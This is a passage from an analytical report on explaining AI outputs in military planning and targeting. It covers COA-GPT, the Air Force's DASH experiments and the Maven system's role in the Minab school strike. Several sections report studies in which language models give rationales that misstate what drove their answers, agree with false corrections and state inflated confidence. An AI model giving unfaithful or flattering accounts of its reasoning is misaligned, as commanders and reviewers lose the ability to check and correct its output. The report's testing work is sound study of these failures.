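People in different roles often wanted the same things, which is a problem for proposals to tailor explanations to each role automatically. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) propose using a language model to tailor explanations to subject experts, data analysts and data scientists. They are surely right that explanations should also cover the data and the quality of the model. But an interface that sorts users by job title may withhold detail that a particular officer needs. Letting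 everyone open every layer of explanation would avoid that risk.

### Explanations that sell wrong advice

The best-known warning about explanations comes from a 2021 online experiment by Bansal and colleagues. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes its design. People made decisions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some got no explanation, and the rest got explanations of the AI's most likely answer, of its two most likely answers, or of either one or two answers depending on the case.

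People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations brought no significant further improvement. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, probably because they made people more willing to agree with the AI either way. Surveys such as *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) repeat the finding, but that survey appears to cite the same experiment, so the number of surveys is little evidence of how well established the finding is.

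An invented example shows how such an explanation can pass a test of task performance. Suppose people choose between two labels with the help of an AI that is right 80% of the time, and the explanation makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept its advice, right or wrong. As with the IMPACT students, their accuracy depends on how much right advice they accept and how much wrong advice they reject. If they accept 80% of right advice and reject 60% of wrong advice without an explanation, their accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%.

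| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Team accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | Team accuracy if the AI is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 40% | 76% | 68% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 50% | 82% | 66% |

With the good AI, the explanation raises accuracy from 76% to 82%, above the 80% people would get by accepting all its advice. But they are no better at telling right advice from wrong, because the gap between their acceptance rates for the two is 40 points in both rows. A slogan such as "trust the system" could have had the same effect. When conditions change and the AI gets worse, the same explanation lowers accuracy. Bansal and colleagues reduced this problem by using an AI that was no better than the people it advised. A military tester could reduce it by including conditions in which the system performs badly.

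### Why satisfaction and understanding mislead

Satisfaction is an even weaker guide. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites a study in which lay users preferred visual explanations but did significantly worse with them. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) points out that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems, so asking users whether they understand a system may measure little more than how fluent the explanation was. A better test is to have users explain the system in their own words and compare the result with an expert's account.

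Even real understanding of an AI does not always improve performance. *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (2024) reports an experiment with 69 people in which a redesigned interface significantly improved their understanding of an AI but not their predictions of what it would do. In the StarCraft study, understanding and performance improved together, perhaps because the faults players learned about were the ones that lost them points. Knowing a lot about a classifier is of little use to an officer if none of it concerns the track on the screen.

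In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied the mistakes people make with AI explanations. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting how an AI would classify things such as the quality of a wine. One version of the display used bars to show how important each factor had been. Some students learned rules about the bars alone, such as "if vinegar taint matters more than alcohol, it is type 1", and ignored how much vinegar or alcohol the wine contained. This strategy is flawed because a factor's importance depends on its value.

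In another version, the bars also showed which way each factor had pushed the decision. All the students who saw it used the sounder strategy of adding up the bars, though they often added only the biggest ones. On the warship, "altitude: very important" has the same defect as the first display, because it doesn't show the officer whether the altitude counts for or against a hostile label. "Altitude: towards hostile" shows the direction and takes no longer to read.

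### Where explanations did help

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports one of the clearest successes. Experts did real tasks from their own work with help from an AI. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw a heatmap of the picture. In the manufacturing task, the heatmap cut the median error rate to a fifth of what it was with the prediction alone. A heatmap shows experts where to look, and they can then judge whether anything is wrong there. An officer can't check the explanation that a track "resembles past threats" in this way, because it doesn't point to anything to look at.

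The effort of checking an explanation probably matters as well. The review *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) cites the finding about over-reliance alongside a study that weighed costs and benefits and found that explanations reduced over-reliance in some situations. A busy person will reasonably accept the answer unchecked if checking the explanation takes nearly as long as doing the task unaided. A check that takes only a glance is worthwhile even when the system is rarely wrong. This is a strong argument for putting the missing transponder reply first on the warship's display and leaving out anything the officer can't verify.

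It also helps if the person knows something the AI does not, as the IMPACT students did, but expertise alone does not guarantee a benefit. *Beyond AI advice* (March 2026) reanalysed data on 16 kinds of explained advice, covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. The expert dermatologists among them did no better with explained advice than with the AI's advice alone.

### Changing the order of work

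The same paper tested an alternative to advice, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person decides the cases on which they disagree. This was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. For the dermatologists, it raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. Because the first person commits to an answer separately from the AI, an explanation cannot persuade them to adopt a wrong one. However, the method needs more staff, and it depends on the second person being good at the disputed cases, which are likely to be the hard ones.

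The StarCraft researchers suggest that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable but unpredictable one, and that designers should treat unpredictability as a drawback. DARPA's next step, the competency programme of 2019, had taken a related approach. It called for systems that could forecast how well they would perform in given conditions. Both approaches give the "when" question priority over the "why" question.

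A planning staff could adopt separate judgements without new software by having an officer rank the courses of action before seeing the AI's recommendation. If the officer's ranking differs from the AI's, the staff knows which plans to question, and a second officer has time to question them. An air defence crew with a missile symbol on the screen doesn't have time for this. The crew would have to agree beforehand what evidence they need before they fire, and the display could then show what is missing.

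## Stated reasons from language models: AI-drafted courses of action

The teams in DARPA's programme had to build extra software to explain what their systems did, whereas a language model can write a plan and a page of reasons for it in a few seconds. Staff officers, who spend much of their time reading each other's reasoning, may find that page easier to use than a heatmap. But the model produces both the plan and the reasons by generating likely text, so the page is not a record of how the model arrived at the plan.

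### How COA-GPT drafts a plan

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a planner built at the US Army Research Laboratory on GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose model from 2023. The software prepares the model for military work with standing instructions rather than retraining. These instructions include short extracts from Army doctrine and the two commands the model may use. One command sends a unit to a point on the map and has it fight anything it meets on the way, and the other sends it to attack a particular enemy unit. Every friendly unit must get a command.

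The software then adds the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of all units with their types and positions. In one version, it also adds a map image. The model returns a name for the plan, an overview of the strategy and a command for each unit, and the software draws the result on a map. The commander comments in ordinary language, and the model revises the plan. Once the commander approves a plan, a simulator runs it.

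In the test scenario, 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy the enemy on the far side and take an objective called Lion East. The river had four bridges, named Bobcat, Wolf, Bear and Lion. The simulator was an adapted version of StarCraft II. A plan gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost.

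COA-GPT's plans scored higher on average than those of earlier AI methods, and higher still after feedback. The best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average. It also lost more friendly units than the other methods, possibly because its units kept their first orders for the whole battle, while the other methods could adjust as they went. The 50 simulated runs of each version covered only five plans, run ten times each, in a game with little randomness.

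Every plan received the same feedback, first that both aviation units should attack the enemy's aviation, and then that the scout should hold Bridge Bobcat while most of the force went after the enemy artillery. So the experiment shows that the model could act on good advice, but not that a commander can work out what advice to give by reading one of its plans and the accompanying overview.

### The Air Force's tests with military staff

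The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with battle managers in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and an Air Force coding team get about two weeks to build tools, which the battle managers then use in a simulated operation. The published accounts, written by press officers and reporters, don't explain how each tool worked, and some may not have been language models.

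Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes the first experiment, held in April 2025. The staff worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. With the software, they decided seven times faster. The software generated three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were "on par with human error". Since the staff always used their existing tools first, practice may account for some of the gain in speed.

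In the second experiment, in July 2025, the task was to choose a weapon for each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* again reported that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds while the staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the AI proposing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

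The volume of output makes such errors harder to catch. According to the U.S. Department of War, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. The department also mentions a case in which 70% of recommendations were valid. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and an officer who spent 30 seconds checking each of the 300 would need two and a half hours for a single problem. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) adds that the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. Ranking reduces the reading, but the officer then needs to know why the top ten were ranked above the rest.

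In the third experiment, in September 2025, staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to draft courses of action, and 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid. Henley gives no figures for the other tools, so this compares the best tool with typical staff.

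The staff were also at a disadvantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers chose problems outside the staff's normal training and gave them about 20 pages to absorb beforehand. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of it. An experienced staff working on a familiar problem would probably do better than 48%. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% is therefore poor evidence that the tools had learned to allow for cloud.

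In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in sequence to identify what was there, match it with a capability and draft courses of action. One captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. But the director said the data analysis was still going on, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, which gives no error rate. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, about the sprint announced that September, mentions workload data but not accuracy.

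Error rates matter even more when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. The last tool might give a sound reason for using a certain missile against a target that the first tool misidentified.

None of these accounts reports whether the tools gave reasons for their plans, or whether any reasons helped staff reject the bad ones. One participant described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", which is a good starting point if staff can tell what is missing.

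### What a planner can offer as a reason

A commander who asks such a system why it chose a plan could get an answer in any of the forms in the table.

| Answer | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | What the plan is meant to do, and claims that staff can check | Whether those claims influenced the plan |
| Visible reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer | Which options and facts the model wrote about, and any slips in the working | Whether the answer followed from the steps |
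| Cited sources | That a document supports a claim, once somebody has opened it | Whether the document is right, and whether the model used it |
| Results from a simulator or planner | How the plan did against an alternative, under stated assumptions | Why the model proposed it, and how a real enemy would respond |

COA-GPT gives its rationale for each plan in a written overview. Its standing instructions require the overview to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. Every plan, good or bad, therefore comes with an argument in its favour.

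A rationale can also describe actions that are not in the plan. In the sample that Goecks and Waytowich print, the overview describes a force that will secure bridgeheads at several points and then make a concentrated attack on the objective. But each unit had only one order for the whole battle, and neither of the available commands could delay the attack until the bridgeheads were secure. An officer who approved the overview would have expected a sequence that the orders could not produce. Staff should therefore read the orders as well, or have software compare them with the overview.

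Visible reasoning gives readers more to check, and a mistake in one step may be easier to spot than a mistake in a polished summary. But in their own 2026 reports, developers treat visible reasoning as an incomplete guide to what produced an answer.

Citations save the most time when they point to a small part of a source. The briefing in the third DASH experiment included spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. An officer could check a citation to one row of such a table in seconds. But if that row is out of date, the plan could still be wrong even though the citation is accurate.

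Simulation is the only one of these answers that tests the plan itself. A staff that wonders why the tool didn't choose Bridge Wolf can run that plan too and compare losses. COA-GPT ran its simulations after the commander had approved the plan, but they would have been more useful before. The simulated enemy was also easy to predict, because it defended fixed positions and its aviation flew a fixed patrol. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that few tactical or operational models not based on physics have ever been adequately validated. Commanders should also see losses separately from the total score, because COA-GPT scored higher than the earlier AI methods but lost more of its own units.

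### The decisive bridge

Testers can check a language model's reasons as they would the warship classifier's, by changing one and seeing whether the output changes. Models often give different answers to the same question, so testers need to run each version many times.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older model, 100 times whether a man of 54 or a woman of 26 was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

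A similar problem could go unnoticed in COA-GPT's scenario, because the objective and one of the bridges share the name Lion. Suppose a model sends its main force over Bridge Lion and calls the bridge decisive because it offers the most direct route to the objective. That reason would be false, because the coordinates in the prompt put the exit of Bridge Lion about 170 map units from the objective in a straight line, further than the exit of any other bridge. The exit of Bridge Wolf is the closest, at 130.

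This proves that the rationale is wrong, but it doesn't show why the model chose the bridge. The model may have misjudged the distance or simply matched the names. To find out, testers could have it draft 20 plans for each of three versions of the input. The results here are invented.

| Version of the input | Main force uses this bridge | Rationales that cite the changed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 of 20 | – |
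| Same name, exit moved 50 units further away | 15 of 20 | Distance: 18 of 20 |
| Same position, renamed Bridge Otter | 4 of 20 | Name: 0 of 20 |

Moving the bridge made almost no difference to the plans, and with 20 runs a change of one plan could easily be chance. Renaming the bridge changed most of the plans, so they depended mainly on its name, although the explanation the commander read was about distance.

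Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. In simplified form, the effect of changing one factor is

effect = sum over the possible choices of (new share × ln(new share / old share))

Renaming the bridge reduces its share from 80% to 20%, an effect of 0.83. Moving it reduces the share from 80% to 75%, an effect of 0.007. The researchers then calculate the correlation, across all factors, between a factor's effect and how often the explanations cite it. Faithful explanations would most often cite the factors with large effects, but nearly all of these cite distance and none cite the name.

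Matton and colleagues used this method on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found explanations of medical answers that misstated which evidence had affected those answers. If Bridge Lion were also undefended, testers would have to vary both advantages together, as with the classifier's overlapping inputs. A faithful explanation can still give a bad reason, such as a ten-year-old load limit that the model did use.

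*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested whether models' visible reasoning is faithful by inserting a subtly flawed argument for a different answer at the start of the reasoning and letting the model continue. An output counted as faithful only if it was consistent from reasoning to answer, with any change of position explained, and the inserted argument had some effect on it. Across 12 openly available models and 7,186 problems, 49.7% of outputs failed. Most failures were inconsistencies, such as reasoning that supported one answer followed by a different answer without explanation.

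That figure may include explanations that would not mislead a user. Read literally, the definition also counts a model as unfaithful if it notices the planted flaw, says so and returns to its original answer, which is what a staff would want. Still, the result gives commanders little reason to assume that a plan follows from the reasoning shown above it. They also cannot infer this from a model's record of correct answers, because accuracy and faithfulness were only weakly related. Larger models were not reliably more faithful, and some of the reinforcement learning that developers use to improve reasoning seemed to reduce faithfulness.

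The researchers could not run the same test properly on many commercial models because the makers prevent outsiders from editing the models' reasoning. Armed forces that want to test these models should probably ask for the ability to edit it in the contract.

A planning staff can run a simpler test itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes asking a model which change to the input would reverse its answer, then making that change to see whether the answer reverses. If the model writes that it would have used Bridge Wolf with the enemy artillery further north, an officer can move the artillery in the unit list and ask for a new plan. The study also checks that the change is small, because a model could always pass by rewriting the whole situation.

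### How much a stated confidence is worth

A planner can also attach a confidence figure to each plan, but current models' figures are often too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers at 90 or above. Its stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right only about 82% of the time. A user who took the 98% literally would expect about 2 wrong answers in 100 and get about 18. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the plain version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

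*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. A model that always states 98% and is right 82% of the time scores 0.173, but would score 0.148 if it stated 82%. The most accurate model in the study was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Poor calibration is not inevitable, though, since two models beat the study's human tester.

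A model's stated confidence may help to rank options even when it is too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it did settle. If this carries over to planning, staff could use a model's confidence to decide which plans to examine first, but not whether any of them is good enough.

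None of these studies used military plans, which are harder to score than exam questions. A staff tries out at most one of the plans it receives, so nobody learns whether the confidence in the others was justified. Confidence expressed in words is no safer to rely on than confidence expressed in numbers. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) examines statements such as "I'm uncertain" and finds that a change of framing can alter what a model reports about its state even when that state has not changed.

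### Scope, data and human-machine interaction

Probasco and colleagues offer commanders three checks to make before relying on a decision-support system. These checks address the "when" question by looking at the conditions in which people use the system.

The check on scope covers what the system should and should not do, and whether anyone has tested it for that. Probasco and colleagues are wary of all-purpose assistants that identify enemy units, draft plans and send commands to vehicles, because people will use them for tasks that nobody has validated. COA-GPT would pass this check only for a narrow purpose. Goecks and Waytowich write that it adapts to new forces and terrain without retraining, but they tested it on one map and leave others for future work. In the third DASH experiment, drafting courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and the director told Breaking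 Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

When assessing the data, the commander asks whether it supports the conclusion. Physics and test firings support a claim about a missile's range, but a claim about where the enemy will move next has much weaker support because the enemy is trying to hide and deceive. The condition of the data also matters. The company behind the tool that scored 97% had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing, so a headquarters that gives the same tool its raw files should not expect the same result.

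The third check covers how the operator understands the output and what person and machine can do together. Probasco and colleagues prefer a display that shows how often unrest followed certain indicators to one that gives a 90% chance of an uprising. A planner could similarly replace "85% likely to succeed" with "took the objective in 34 of 40 simulated runs against an enemy that did not move". The percentage is the same, but the second version alerts the commander to the risk that the enemy will move, which the runs did not test.

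### "You are right, I have corrected it"

Suppose the officer who measured the distances tells the model that Bridge Wolf is closer. The model replies, "You are right, I have corrected it," and produces a plan that crosses at Wolf. Correcting an error this way is quick and natural, and it may be enough for this plan.

When an officer corrects a language model, its reply is weak evidence that it has fixed the error. Probasco and colleagues warn that the justifications language models make up tend to fit what the user expects, and the correction shows what the officer expects. Testers can measure this tendency by giving the model false corrections as well as true ones. If it agrees with 95% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that a correction was right by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

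The officer also has to check the orders. The new overview may name Bridge Wolf while some tanks still have orders to cross at Lion, because a model's text and answer can differ, as they did in the tests by Han and colleagues. Other parts of the plan may also have changed, because COA-GPT writes a complete new plan after each comment. In the published example, the second revision did keep the aviation order from the first. An interface could list every order that differs from the previous version, so that the officer does not have to rely on the model to preserve the rest.

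Even when every order in a plan has been corrected, the model may still have the fault that caused the error. The correction moved one force to another bridge but did not change the model's tendency to match names, which could reappear on the next mission with an Objective Bear and a Bridge Bear. Similarly, with the infrared weapon in the second DASH experiment, an officer could tell the tool that the sky is cloudy and get a better plan, then have to repeat the remark for the next target. A rule outside the model that rejects infrared weapons in heavy cloud would prevent the error for every target. In the case where 70% of recommendations were valid, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the figure to more than 90%, which no conversation about individual plans could have done.

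An AI-drafted plan can be wrong because of errors in the model's instructions, which the commander never sees. COA-GPT's standing instructions include a sample plan for the model to imitate. The sample uses a command that is not one of the two allowed, and its order for an aviation unit has an infantry unit's identification number. It is unknown whether these errors caused any bad orders. If they did, a commander who kept correcting the orders in conversation would not have found the cause.

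Staff should check a repair in a new conversation that doesn't contain the correction, because a model may avoid Bridge Lion only while the officer's comment is in the conversation. They can then give it the original mission several times, followed by versions with the names swapped and a mission in which the bridge that shares the objective's name is the best choice.

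## Checking a proposed target at speed: the Maven Smart System in 2026

The officers approving targets for the US campaign against Iran had less opportunity to check an AI recommendation than a planning staff, which can ask a language model for the same plan 20 times before acting on it. The campaign began on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, which Palantir Technologies makes for the US military. On the first day, two missiles destroyed a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Whether the software contributed to the mistake is still in dispute.

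### What Maven combines and proposes

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, reports that several contractors trained image-recognition models for the project to detect objects such as vehicles, and that Palantir built the Maven Smart System to show such detections on one screen with other intelligence. An image model may mistake one vehicle for another, while intelligence stored in a database may have been right when somebody entered it but wrong ten years later.

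Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) and International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War, Speeding 'Kill Chain'* (2026) also describe the system. Many of the claims about it come from the company that sells it or from anonymous officials.

| Claim about Maven | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| It combines more than 150 data inputs | Los Angeles Times, in its own words |
| It turns an observed threat into a targeting task, weighs the available forces and offers a commander options | A Pentagon official in an online demonstration, as Newsmax reports |
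| It classifies potential targets and suggests weapons and the order of attack | International Business Times, without a named source |
| Users can question it in ordinary language, through Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon replaces that model | Newsmax |
| It cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes before the Iran campaign | Unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's internal review |
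| It helped US forces carry out more than twice as many strikes a day with far fewer analysts | Palantir's chief technology officer |
| Commanders make the final decision | Palantir |

Most of these claims describe Maven's inputs and outputs, with little about what a reviewer sees beside a proposed target, such as the age of the evidence or any reasons against a strike. Central Command, which ran the campaign, has not described the software's role in detail, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on its performance.

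People still approve strikes. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders have traditionally taken part in the process. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven now sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. The later reviewers therefore work from material that the software has assembled.

During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi takes this account of Maven's role from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and describes the three men in the vehicle as farm workers going home. Two died, and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. If the account is right, Maven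 correctly detected a vehicle, but that detection could not settle the main question of who was in it.

### What happened in Minab

The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

Other details are less certain. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported Iranian claims that between 168 and 180 people died, and quoted a journalist who said nobody had independently confirmed any figure. She also alleged that the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard sailors and that Iran was using the children as shields. Even if she is right about the pupils, their parents' military service would not make the school a military target.

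The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* quoted two unnamed officials as saying that investigators thought US forces were probably responsible but had not reached a conclusion. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation had told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel knew within hours that the strike was American.

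Those officials describe a series of small failures. The site's record still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Staff then entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

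None of the Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their numbers by roughly 90% across several teams, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Their review was not mandatory, but it had become routine in recent years. The officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The officials' account is partly compatible with this, because the false entry was years older than the war and staff working from it on paper could have made the same mistake. "Recommended" is also vague. It could mean that Maven picked the site out of a large database, or that it ranked a site people had already put on a list. The reported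 over-reliance on AI is a separate failure, in which staff misjudged which errors the software would catch and lacked an answer to the question "When do you fail?"

*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg article reprinted in The Straits Times, also attributes the strike partly to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. It shares several phrases with the Los Angeles Times account, so the two probably draw on the same reporting and should not count as independent confirmation.

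### The official findings and the hearing

Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, under a general from outside Central Command. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the main investigation had been nearly complete for months. Yet in October the Pentagon told Bloomberg that it was ongoing, while unnamed sources said senior officials meant to hold the report until after the 3 November elections. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

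The most recent public official findings therefore come from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran. It reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

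Congress may force publication. The House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar aims. But under the House wording, the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning was general and not a finding about Minab. It is fair, because an approval adds little protection if nobody has compared the target's record with a recent photograph.

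### What a reviewer needs before approving

A faithful answer to "Why is this a target?" could be that the database lists the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but the reviewer still could not tell whether that entry was a week or ten years old. An answer to a why question should therefore include the source and date of each item of evidence. The table applies this to Minab, using facts that journalists have reported.

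| What the reviewer asks | What the display should contain | What it could have shown for Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Who says so, and since when? | The original source, the date of the observation and the date of the last human check | A classification from years earlier |
| What has changed since? | Images from then and now, side by side | New walls and entrances by 2017 |
| What speaks against it? | Signs of civilian use, and any dissenting notes | Play markings in 2018, an analyst's remarks from 2019 and the school's own website |
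| Which checks did nobody make? | A list of skipped checks, with the name of whoever skipped them | No review by the civilian-harm team |
| Who else holds this entry? | Every system and target list with a copy | The main database and Maven, but not the system with the analyst's remarks |

The third row is a version of the Navy's display of evidence for and against a threat. The fourth row matters because a reviewer who sees no warning about civilians may think that somebody checked for them and found none, even if nobody checked.

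The date in the first row has to be the date of the observation. When one system copies a record from another, it may stamp the copy with the day of the transfer, and a photograph from 2013 then appears under a date from last week. The display should also show which items share an origin, because a system with 150 inputs can make one old report look like broad agreement. Suppose a site is five times as likely to be reported as military if it is military as if it is not. Three independent reports multiply the odds that it is military by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If the second and third reports copied the first, the three together multiply the odds by only 5.

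Age matters even when nobody has noticed a change. If a fraction *c* of sites change their use each year, the chance that an entry is still right after *t* years is

chance still right = (1 − *c*)^*t*

If 2% of entries became outdated each year (an invented rate), an entry would be 98% likely to be right after one year and about 82% likely after ten. Of 50 targets that depend on ten-year-old entries, about nine would no longer be what the record says. A short-staffed team could use such estimates to set priorities, starting with the oldest unchecked entries near places where civilians live.

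A language model that answers questions about a target also needs these records. It can turn an old entry into a paragraph that sounds certain, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer, so each claim should link to a dated original record.

### Correcting an entry everywhere

The analyst's remarks of 2019 are the most troubling detail in the officials' account, because somebody apparently saw the problem almost seven years before the strike. Correcting an error in a shared database takes more than writing it down. A workable procedure might go as follows:

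1. The analyst attaches the correction and its evidence to the original record.
2. The database immediately marks the entry as disputed.
3. Every system with a copy adds the same mark, including to target lists and strike plans that used the entry.
4. Someone with authority settles the dispute, and the old version stays visible as withdrawn so that nobody enters it again.
5. Each system confirms that it has made the change.

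The last step is easy to neglect. If five systems hold a copy and a correction has a 90% chance of reaching each, it reaches all five only 59% of the time. A safer design would have the approval screen fetch the current version of the original record before anyone can approve the target. On a ship that has lost its connection, the screen could at least show when it last fetched the record.

A correction can also be wrong, or the enemy can stage one by painting playground markings on a barracks, so the second step only marks the entry as disputed. This blocks approval until a person has looked at the entry, and the delay does little harm if the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow.

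Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for anything that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. This is plausible and welcome, but the account doesn't show what share of anomalies the function catches. Testers could plant outdated entries in a practice list and count how many the function flags, along with how many sound entries it flags by mistake.

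They should test the new function together with the reviewers, because people may check less once software checks for them. Suppose reviewers alone catch 60% of bad entries, the new function catches 50%, and reviewers who rely on it catch only 10% of the rest. Together they catch 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%, which is less than the reviewers caught alone. Some Central Command staff reportedly relied on such a check when the software did not yet have one.

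### How much time reviewers have

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Newsmax cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes. Neither figure is the time a reviewer spends on a target, since many people work at once and may have checked some targets weeks earlier. A rough estimate is

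minutes per check = (reviewers × minutes each works) / (targets × checks per target)

If 30 reviewers each work 12 hours to check 1,000 targets, and each target needs three checks, they have an average of 7.2 minutes per check. These staffing figures are invented because the Pentagon has not published real ones.

The published evidence is mostly indirect. The officials who said that hours of work shrank to minutes were describing preparing target lists, not verifying them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that reviewers' windows of time are "exceedingly small", but gave no measurement. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting aid, are a reason for caution. They suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, but Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect and that the controversy reflects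 the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

If the civilian-harm team needs half an hour to review each target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Ten people working 12-hour days would need just over four days, and the one person left at Central Command would need about six weeks.

### Horowitz and Kahn's experiment

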